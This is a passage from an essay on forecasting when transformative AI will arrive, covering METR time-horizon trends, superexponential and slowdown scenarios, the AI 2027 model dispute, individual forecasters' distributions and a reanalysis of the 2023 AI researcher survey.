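METR expects the 50% and 80% horizons to grow at similar rates, but data from real work suggest that their growth rates can differ. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks inside the company. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. But the curve also flattened, with *k* falling from 1.0 to 0.66, so the 80% horizon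 rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These horizons are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points and extrapolated to much shorter tasks.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches similar 80% horizons for real work: 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine at Google. He calculates that forecasts on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long. That gap is about five doublings, or nearly two years at 131 days each, and he thinks it is widening. Part of it may reflect whose work is timed, since an expert who knows the code can finish a task several times faster than METR's contractors. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, so a gap between kinds of work needn't mean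 a slower trend.

The weights below are invented, but they show how to combine these uncertainties.

| What is uncertain | Possible values | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 89, 131 or 207 days | 30%, 50%, 20% |
| True starting horizon | 32, 16 or 8 hours (−1, 0 or +1 doubling) | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| Required reliability | 50% or 80% (0 or +2 doublings) | 50%, 50% |
| Gap between METR's tasks and real projects | none or eightfold (0 or +3 doublings) | 50%, 50% |

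Each of the 36 combinations has a probability, which is the product of its weights, and a date, which is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. With the combinations sorted by date, the cumulative probability reaches 10% at 390 days, 50% at 705 and 90% at 1,229. The median is therefore just under two years, and the 80% interval runs from about 13 months to 3.4 years.

The median is later than the 440 days that the middle doubling time gave, because higher reliability and messier projects can only add doublings. The spread is probably too narrow. Multiplying the weights treats the uncertainties as independent, but if METR has overestimated the newest models, the true starting horizon is shorter and the recent trend is also slower. Errors that push the date in the same direction make very early and very late dates more likely. The calculation also assumes that the doubling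 time, whatever it is, will stay constant.

### If each doubling is faster than the last

Growth is superexponential if the doubling time itself shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Then *n* doublings take

131 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 1,310 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) days.

As *n* grows, the total approaches 1,310 days but never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into about 3.6 years.

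| Horizon, starting from 16 hours | Steady 131-day doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 443 days | 393 days |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 913 days | 681 days |
| A working century | 1,783 days | 998 days |
| Ten thousand working years | 2,653 days | 1,155 days |

Assuming that each doubling takes less time than the last brings the forecast date for a month-long horizon forward by only 50 days, but the date for a century-long horizon by more than two years. The assumption also makes the starting point almost irrelevant. Even if the best AI could do only tasks that take a person a millionth of a second, it would reach tasks that take a working month within 1,289 days. With a constant doubling time, it would take 14 years.

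The assumption determines the early percentiles of a forecast. For example, suppose the milestone is a horizon of a working century and the doubling time has the same three values and weights as before. One forecaster expects every doubling to take the same time, while another puts a 45% chance on each doubling taking less time than the last. The next table shows how each forecast changes if the starting horizon is one hour instead of 16.

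| Percentile | Steady: start at 16 hours → 1 hour | With 45% on shrinking: start at 16 hours → 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1,211 → 1,567 days | 678 → 751 days |
| 50th | 1,783 → 2,307 days | 1,211 → 1,567 days |
| 90th | 2,817 → 3,645 days | 2,817 → 3,645 days |

A sixteenfold error in the main measurement delays the 10th percentile by almost a year in the steady forecast, but by only 73 days in the mixed one, where the early dates come almost entirely from the choice of curve.

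The figures in Timothy Lee's article suggest that time horizons are doubling faster. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, a doubling about every 190 days. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 100 days, with a range of 64 to 147 days depending on where Opus 4.6's horizon falls within its interval.

The difference may understate the acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found little increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models made most of the increase from 3 to 30 minutes during the slower period.

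But a trend that has sped up once may then continue at a steady rate. o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering, and that change in method could have raised the rate once without making each later doubling faster than the one before. METR also compared curves on models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a superexponential curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

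METR's November study of Anthropic leaves the same ambiguity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI itself, with great uncertainty, and warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the results for public models alone are compatible with a single jump, and that the case for continuing acceleration depends on unreleased models. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

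### The dispute over AI 2027's model

The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of rapid progress, forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder. It gave 40% to 45% of its weight to a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and about 10% to a trend that slows down. The project then shortened the forecast time further by assuming that AI would speed up research along the way.

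The argument that each doubling in the length of project AI can handle will take less time than the last is based partly on an analogy with people. Someone who can manage a one-month project may need many new skills to manage a two-month one, but going from one year to two seems to require fewer. If AI is similar, later doublings should be easier, and at some point an AI might be able to handle a project of any length.

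In 2025 titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that the superexponential curve had little support. Another critic varied the starting horizon from 15 milliseconds to four hours and found that the dates in the superexponential runs hardly changed. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity test for influential forecasting models. The critic who ran this test also suspected double counting. If AI's help with research caused the recent speed-up in METR's data, the model shouldn't use that speed-up to justify a shrinking doubling time and then add AI's help again.

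The forecasters replied that the measured starting horizon did matter, since changing it moved the model's overall median from 2027 to 2035. They accepted that the results for very short starting horizons were probably wrong, because they had chosen the probability of superexponential growth with current models in mind. They would have chosen a much lower one if AI could do only a few milliseconds of work. They also agreed that the assumption deserved more prominence and that the model should ideally let growth become superexponential after any doubling. They defended counting AI's help with research separately, and argued that every AGI forecast needs some intuitive estimates, which are better published than left vague.

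The critics seem right that the choice of curve largely determined the early dates. Those dates could still be right, and a forecaster who uses only a steady exponential has also chosen a curve. The fix is to give each curve a weight, publish the weights and show each curve's result separately.

The AI Futures Model, built later by the same team, represents computing power and research labour explicitly. It initially gave later dates, mainly because it assumed AI would help less with research before fully automating it. As described earlier, its most aggressive version then gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the team inferred in November 2026. By then Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thought an intelligence explosion would come in 2027 after all, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

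### How a slowdown stretches the late tail

The opposing case is that AI has improved because companies have rapidly increased its inputs, and they can't keep doing so. Suppose horizons double each time the computing power used for training grows by some fixed factor, and that this power now grows fourfold every year. If better hardware provides 40% more computing power per dollar each year, spending has to grow about 2.9-fold a year to provide the rest. After four years, a company that now spends $10 billion on training would need to spend almost $670 billion.

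If spending then levelled off, computing power would grow by only 40% a year, and each doubling of the horizon would take about four times as long. An electricity shortage could have the same effect even if investors were willing to pay, since new power stations and grid connections take years to build. Software improvements might compensate, but researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

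*METR Time Horizons* identifies a limit that could come sooner. Companies have recently moved much more of their computing budget into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than the total budget only while its share of that budget is small. The post therefore predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, though its median estimate of the time until AGI is still only three years.

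METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident. It ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the company's speed-up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. Both findings can be true because companies also spend on experiments, data and staff.

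The slowdown case in the worked example assumes that each doubling takes four times as long from two years after the start. The table compares this case with the earlier assumptions and with a mixture that gives 50% weight to the steady trend, 20% to shrinking doubling times and 30% to the slowdown.

| Assumption | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Still waiting after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
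| Steady doublings | 390 days | 705 days | 1,229 days | 1% |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 329 days | 567 days | 896 days | 0% |
| Slowdown after two years | 390 days | 705 days | 2,726 days | 23% |
| Mixture | 385 days | 705 days | 1,678 days | 8% |

The slowdown affects only later dates, so it doesn't change the 10th percentile or the median, which both fall within the first two years. Someone who becomes convinced that money will run out in 2029 therefore has good reason to raise the chance of a very long wait, but hardly any reason to lower the chance of arrival by 2028. An earlier slowdown, or an agreement between companies to pause, would move the median too.

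### A base rate as a check

A forecaster can check the result against a method that ignores measured trends. The simplest version is based on how often fields that have failed to reach a goal for many years reach it in the next few. Tom Davidson developed this approach for AGI and called it "semi-informative priors" because it uses rough information, such as when the field began and how often ambitious research projects succeed, but no details about current AI.

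Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Let *p* be the chance that a well-informed person would have given to success in the first year. On a standard choice of prior, the chance of success within the next *k* trials, after *n* failures, is

*k*/(*n* + 1/*p* − 1 + *k*).

AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so there have been about 70 yearly failures. If *p* is 1 in 100, the chance of AGI within the next four years is 4/(70 + 99 + 4), or 2.3%. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, it is 0.4%.

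The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Researchers make more attempts in a year when they have more money and computing power, so each doubling of computing power could count as a trial instead. With 70 doublings so far, eight more in the next four years and *p* still at 1 in 100, the chance is 4.5%.

These numbers are too low to use as forecasts, because they leave out everything AI has learned to do. They are useful for showing how strong the remaining evidence must be to justify a given forecast. The lognormal forecaster from earlier gives AGI an 18% chance within four years. Getting there from 2.3% requires evidence that is about nine times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. METR's trend and the automation of coding might well be that strong. The critic who gives 1.4% is below the 2.3% starting point, so they must either believe that recent progress in AI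 is evidence against early AGI or defend a lower starting chance.

### What the fit leaves out

A confidence interval for the doubling time assumes exponential growth, and the data may not show whether that growth will continue. Suppose the horizon follows an S-shaped logistic curve that levels off at one working year, or 2,000 hours. At a horizon of 16 hours, the growth rate would be less than 1% below the exponential rate, and even at 167 hours it would be only 8% below. With horizons uncertain by a factor of two or more, nobody could detect the difference. METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no slowing and because small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. This instability is a reason not to estimate a ceiling from the chart, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

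Trend fits can also underestimate progress. At the time of the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Extending the paper's trend, a doubling every seven months, from o3's release gives about five hours for February 2026, which is at the bottom of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

The miss was much larger for a related measure, the horizon on problems a model must solve without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers gave a median forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model scored close to the test's maximum, so its exact horizon is unclear, but even the low end of the estimate, 8 minutes, is above the forecast.

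A forecaster can estimate the size of such errors by hiding the latest data, fitting the trend to the rest and checking how far its predictions are from the hidden data. If the misses are often several times larger than the fit's intervals allow, the published distribution should be wider by a similar factor. But this test only covers kinds of failure that have already happened, and a shortage of electricity or fully automated research would be new.

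## Distributions published by individual forecasters

After fitting a trend, a forecaster still has to decide how much to widen the resulting distribution. A few people publish their final distributions, which are useful examples of how an informed person combines a central estimate with tails, but they aren't measurements.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gives his own distribution and reports several others, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch. Dwarkesh Patel gave his forecast in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave his in a reply to Ord.

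| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Reported March 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Mode 2028, median 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and is doubling the pace of science and technology | Median 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
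| Greenblatt | 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Median about 5 years away | 25% within 2.5 years |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as well and as quickly as a person | Median 2032 | "Super wide", no figures |
| Erdil | Reported March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | No figures |

These are five different events, so the fifteen years between Kokotajlo's median and Erdil's don't measure how much they disagree. Ord's milestone also requires AI to be changing the world already, while a system that only its developer has used could meet Kokotajlo's.

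### A late tail behind an early forecast

Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI soon, gives about a one in four chance that it will take more than ten years. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term, with 28% before January 2029, 35% in the following term, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The most likely single year is 2028, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year is only 27%.

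Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts both have longer late tails than a lognormal distribution would. As of early 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th percentile is about one year away, his median four years and his 90th percentile about 25. A lognormal with the same 10th percentile and median would put the 90th percentile at 16 years. The same calculation for Ord's forecast gives 48 years, while his own figure is 100. The extra weight on late dates makes sense if growth in computing power may slow down before AGI arrives. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave a possible slowdown as one reason forecasters might become less certain if AGI starts to look further away.

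Few people who heard of *AI 2027* saw the forecasters' distributions. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By June 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his median for an intelligence explosion to 2028. Ord expects many people to treat an uneventful 2027 as a refutation, because news outlets reported an illustrative scenario as a precise prediction.

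Kokotajlo has kept moving his median, both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an Automated Coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had again become slightly shorter. Changes of a year or two are small compared with an 80% interval of more than twenty years, though they look erratic to someone who follows only the medians.

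The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also shows how forecasters adjust a model's output by judgement. For Brendan Halstead, the team's model produced a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the chance that there would be no Automated Coder by January 2035.

Kokotajlo instead became slightly more confident, because extrapolations from three measures gave him similar dates. But he chose the parameters for all three extrapolations and used the same model for each, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be. The team acknowledges that its existing views may have biased its choices. Its forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown.

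### Bearish for a few years, bullish after that

Patel expected a wait mainly because current models don't learn from experience as an employee does. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast and found he couldn't teach them his preferences in a way that lasted. In June 2025 he said he would bet at even odds on AI that learns on the job like a person by 2032, and on AI that can do a small company's taxes from start to finish by 2028. He was "bearish" on transformative AI in the next few years, but he called superintelligence in 2028 plausible and thought it made sense to prepare for it.

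He described AGI timelines as "very lognormal" and summed this up as "either this decade or bust". The two descriptions don't quite match. For example, if the wait for AGI is lognormal with a median of seven years and a log-standard deviation of 1.2, the chance of arrival in a particular year, as estimated at the start, falls from 9% in the third year to 3% in the tenth. But much of that drop occurs because AGI will probably have arrived before the tenth year. If it hasn't arrived in an earlier year, its chance of arriving falls only from 11% in the third year to 8% in the tenth.

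Patel's argument implies a much sharper fall in the yearly chance of arrival. He thought supplies of chips, electricity and money were too limited for training compute to keep growing at its recent rate beyond 2030. A distribution with a steady yearly chance until about 2030 and a much lower chance afterwards would describe this belief better than a lognormal.

Kokotajlo replied that he and Patel nearly agreed about taxes and seriously disagreed only about when AI would learn on the job, for which Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2028. He expected automated coding to speed up AI research so much that an advance that seemed due in 2032 would arrive within months. Greenblatt, whose median for dramatic change was then also around 2032, disputed that learning on the job was a fundamental obstacle. He thought AI could learn from feedback much as people do, though current models did it less well.

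Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, restated his position as moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. He expected AGI, now defined as AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within a decade or two, and thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. His new argument was that AI companies were paying to train models in specific skills, such as using Excel, which would hardly be worthwhile if models would soon learn those skills on the job.

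The December essay is consistent with the June forecast, but it gives no percentiles, so a reader can't tell whether Patel's chance of superintelligence by 2028 had changed. In the essay, Patel also expected AI models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, a prediction that people can check sooner. In July, Wiblin (2026) reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year. If that happens, it will be evidence against the slow part of Patel's forecast, although he associated AGI with revenue in the trillions.

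### Three answers to one question

In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. The median was about 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. Ord points out that the three distributions had much the same shape and overlapped a lot. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

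In more recent forecasts, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance that AI would outperform top human experts by then. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that a milestone close to the second would be reached by some point in 2027. So although their medians once differed by nine years, the two forecasters gave fairly similar chances of very early arrival.

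Many public forecasts give too little information for even this comparison. In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that powerful AI would possibly arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that the probability the company gave to the earlier date is unclear, though some of its statements sounded like more than 50%.

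### Does disagreement justify a broad distribution?

Ord argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Someone with a narrow distribution must think it very unlikely that any of the informed people who disagree with them sees the question more clearly. Ord says that, between equals, the other person sees it more clearly half the time. He adds that most of the informed people who disagree have broad distributions themselves.

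His second reason applies even to someone who deferred entirely to Kokotajlo, because that person would still have an 80% interval of about 1 to 25 years.

Disagreement among the forecasters widens the distribution further. Ord suggests that a mixture of the three 2023 forecasts would be a reasonable position. Suppose each forecast is lognormal with a log-standard deviation of 1.2, a figure invented for this example. Cotra's forecast, with a median of 13 years, would then have an 80% interval of about 3 to 60 years. An equal mixture of all three would have nearly the same median but an 80% interval of about 2 to 92 years, and the chance of arrival within four years would rise from 16% to 23%.

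But the argument doesn't establish how much weight each person deserves. Forecasters read the same papers and charts, and adopt parts of each other's views. In the August update, for example, Kokotajlo interpreted surveys of Anthropic's staff as showing that AI's boost to coding speed, measured as the speed-up minus one, was doubling about every three and a half months. He used five months instead, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. In his simplest model, where the speed-up has to rise from 2 to 20 times, that change delays an Automated Coder by about six months. A reader who averages Kokotajlo's forecast with Greenblatt's therefore counts part of Greenblatt's opinion twice.

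If forecaster A reports an equal mixture of her own view and B's, while B reports only his own, averaging the two reports gives B's view a weight of 75%. This shifts the centre towards B and can make the result too narrow, because A's independent view gets too little weight. Greenblatt tries to limit the problem by publishing probabilities closer to what he would believe without deferring to others. He says that full deference would make his distribution a bit wider, move its median later and raise the probability he gives to very early arrival.

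Shared evidence is therefore a reason to weight people's forecasts carefully, but it does not justify a narrow distribution. A forecaster who realises that several people agree because they relied on the same chart should usually become less certain.

A more serious objection is that averaging people's views can replace thinking about their arguments. The researcher Abram Demski admitted that his median for superintelligence had shifted between decades away and less than ten years away, depending on whom he had talked to most recently. Mixing the two estimates would give him a broad distribution, but he still wouldn't know which arguments were good.

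In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi pressed Demski to give arguments for his forecast. Demski put the chance of AI that rapidly improves itself by 2029 at about 50%. He first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near human level. Tsvi answered that it wouldn't be a coincidence, because models learn mainly from text that people wrote. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it, but pointed to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which could take models beyond human examples. The debate then turned to whether skills learned on such problems carry over to other work.

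Wiblin lists that question among four that divide people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who expect it 15 or more years later. The other three are how many different skills AI needs to run AI research alone, whether some crucial ability such as original insight is still missing, and how far a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research. His own forecast is also broad. He finds full automation of AI research plausible by 2028 but sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s.

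A forecaster who assigns probabilities to questions like these can end up with the same distribution as one who averages experts, but the two would respond differently to new evidence. If researchers found that skills from checkable tasks carry over well to other tasks, the first forecaster would know which part of the distribution to change, while the second would have to wait for the experts to change their minds. Deferring to experts is reasonable for people who can't assess the technical arguments, but specialists who only average each other's medians add no information.

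Some of the breadth of Ord's distribution may also come from a vague milestone. Besides a possible takeover, his examples of transformative AI include making half of all people permanently unemployable and doubling the pace of technological progress. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* argued that these could happen years apart and would need separate distributions. Another replied that an AI able to do the last two would speed up AI research so much that the rest would soon follow, and the first commenter became less sure. Ord has defended the loose definition by saying that he wants to forecast the deadline for making AI safe. A precise milestone, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, would require a second forecast of how it relates to that deadline.

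In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord kept his median of 2038, though he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He listed fourteen mistakes that people make about AI timelines, most of which produce dates that are too early. Forecasters assume that the current benchmark is the last one AI has to pass, that spending will keep growing at the same rate, or that AI will do something because it could. They also confuse intelligence with the ability to do a job. Ord compared a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who might still need six months to 20 years to gain the experience for a senior role. He also warned against discarding error bars and dismissing dissenting experts, which can lead forecasters to overlook the chance of very early arrival as easily as very late arrival.

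### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it more attention than its probability alone would justify. The world is least prepared for AI that comes soon, and fewer people are competing to do the work now. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little, while specialists in AI risk may already hedge too much.

Greenblatt accepts that distributions should be wide but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He thinks early arrival is more dangerous, and also easier to plan for because less will have changed by then. He also thinks that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. A LessWrong commenter objected that this focus does harm, because companies such as Anthropic use the prospect of early AGI to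 justify building more powerful systems.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought presents as a rough note, separates the probability of each timeline from how much good a given effort would do if that timeline came true. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years and another helps only if it arrives later. Ord gives early arrival a 20% chance, so the early project is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good, when it helps, as the later one. At 50%, which is Greenblatt's figure for automated AI research, it only has to do more good than the later one. Ord and Greenblatt could therefore choose different projects even if they agreed on how much good each would do when it helps.

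The same reasoning applies to projects that take years to have an effect, such as founding an organisation or completing a PhD. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years, and he gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by then. If its arrival would make the book worthless, the book retains 80% of its expected value. Extending his distribution to ten years gives roughly a 43% chance, so a ten-year project retains about 57%. To be worth choosing over an immediate project, it would need to do about 1.8 times as much good if transformative AI didn't arrive first. Ord notes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, and guesses that an option taking five to ten years would remain the best about half the time.

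That guess depends on both his late median and the width of his distribution. If the deadline is Kokotajlo's milestone, then under Kokotajlo's distribution the book would keep less than half of its value and a ten-year project about a quarter. The ten-year project would have to do about four times as much good as an immediate one to be equally worthwhile. Both distributions are broad, but someone deciding whether to start a PhD could draw opposite conclusions from them.

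Late arrival also changes which plans are worth making. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, different companies may lead the field, and China will have had 13 years to develop its own chips under American export controls. Ord therefore advises against relying too heavily on whoever holds power today. Each person doesn't need to prepare for every date, as long as the community as a whole does. Someone well placed to act now can do so while someone else spends a decade building an institution.

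An official who hears that experts find timelines from 1 to 25 years credible might feel free to choose the most convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Planning only for the most likely period is also a mistake, since Kokotajlo's forecast gives AGI just a 35% chance of arriving in the most likely presidential term. Waiting for the experts to agree doesn't help either, because they may not agree until AGI is about to arrive. The mayor needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts next year, and should start building lava barriers that will take ten years to finish.

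## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

People who publish their own AI timelines are a small, self-selected group, and many of them work on AI risk. Surveys also reach researchers who would not otherwise have written down a forecast. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year.

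### Two milestones, asked about in two ways

The survey defined its two main milestones in similar terms. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption by companies, and to ignore work where being human is inherently an advantage, such as jury service. The question about tasks received 1,714 answers, and the one about occupations received 774.

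Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them started from fixed probabilities and said how many years it would take until the chance of arrival reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half started from fixed years and gave the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for occupations). Adamczewski has published the raw answers. These are from the people who started from fixed years:

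| Milestone | 15th percentile of answers | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 18.3% | 50% |
| All tasks within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 34.7% | 75% |
| All tasks within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 54.6% | 95% |
| All occupations within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 6.0% | 10% |
| All occupations within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 12.3% | 30% |
| All occupations within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 24.7% | 60% |

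The typical respondent to the occupations question considered full automation unlikely even within 50 years. The median probability was 0% for the next ten years, 2% for 20 years and 10% for 50 years. But the mean for 20 years was 12.3%, about six times the median. The half of respondents who gave 2% or less can contribute at most one percentage point to that mean, so the other half must have averaged at least 22.6%. About one in seven respondents gave 30% or higher for 20 years, a spread that the median alone does not show. For 50 years, the same calculation puts the upper half's average at 39% or more.

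That spread reflects disagreement between people. The answers from the other half of the sample give a better idea of one person's uncertainty. The median answers for when machines would outdo people at all tasks were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. Each median was taken separately, so perhaps nobody gave exactly this forecast. Together, they form a forecast centred on the 2040s, with a 10% chance by 2028.

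### How three answers become a curve

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, then averaged the resulting curves at each date, a method called a linear pool. The gamma distribution is a standard choice for waiting times. It has two parameters, shape and scale, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three.

Fitting a gamma curve sometimes barely changes the answers. A curve that reaches 50% at 20 years can also give 10% at 5 years and 88% at 50, which is very close to the median answers for tasks. But the fit distorts Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which gave a 10% chance of AGI within about a year, 50% within four years and 90% within 25. The gamma curve that fits it best by the survey's method gives roughly 13% within one year and 99% within 25, so the chance of a wait longer than 25 years falls from 10% to about 1%.

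The method chooses the curve that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. By that measure, moving a 90% answer to 99% is no worse than moving a 50% answer to 59%, even though the first change multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by less than 1.5. The fit therefore tends to be poor in the tails. Adamczewski found that when the curve missed one of the three points badly, it was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

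Adamczewski refitted the answers with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and tried a logarithmic penalty that is more sensitive to errors in small probabilities. Neither changed the combined forecast much, because most of the original fits were acceptable. The gamma curves therefore don't explain the headline dates, though they are a poor guide to what individual respondents think about the tails.

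### Mean curves and median curves

The choice between a mean and a median has a much larger effect. Suppose five respondents give an early date chances of 0%, 0%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The median is 2%, but the mean is 12.4% because one respondent expects fast progress. For a much later date, the same five might say 20%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100%. The median is then 95%, but the one sceptic pulls the mean down to 77%. A median curve therefore starts below the mean curve and later crosses it.

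Adamczewski saw the median overtake the mean for both milestones and for every occupation he plotted. In the occupations data, most respondents give very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, while a small group gives much higher ones. For 2080 and 2100, answers cluster near 0% and near 100%. By 2200 the median is above the mean. For 2500 most respondents are nearly certain, but the remaining doubters keep the mean well below the median.

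His preferred forecast uses the median and also combines the answers about tasks and occupations, weighting them equally. The table compares this forecast with his rerun of the original method.

| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

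(Grace and colleagues give 2116 as the median year for occupations, and the rerun gives 2110. Small changes in code and data cleaning can have this sort of effect. They have likewise reported the 2022 survey's date for tasks as both 2059 and 2060.)

The date of 2073 lies between the two original medians, as expected, but taking the median has removed probability from both tails. By 2048 the original tasks curve had passed 50% and the occupations curve had passed 10%, so an equal average of the two would give at least a 30% chance of arrival by then. The merged median gives 20%. By 2103 the two original curves were still below 80% and 50%, so their average would be under 65%, but the merged median gives 80%.

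Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and only moderate confidence in merging the questions. He is much more confident that any summary should show how much respondents disagree. The middle half of their estimates for the chance of automation by 2048 ran from 1% to 60%. The narrow band around the curve in the published graph showed how precisely the survey had measured the average, but a casual reader could easily take it for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. AI Impacts recommended his report and the accompanying open code in its announcement, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

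If the minority who expect fast progress understood the question, the mean curve seems more useful than the median for judging how likely fast progress is, because the median does not reflect how high that minority's probabilities are.

### Wording effects larger than the disagreements

Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so full automation of labour should be feasible at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence. In the answers, full automation comes about 69 years later. This gap, which was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, is hard to interpret as a belief about AI.

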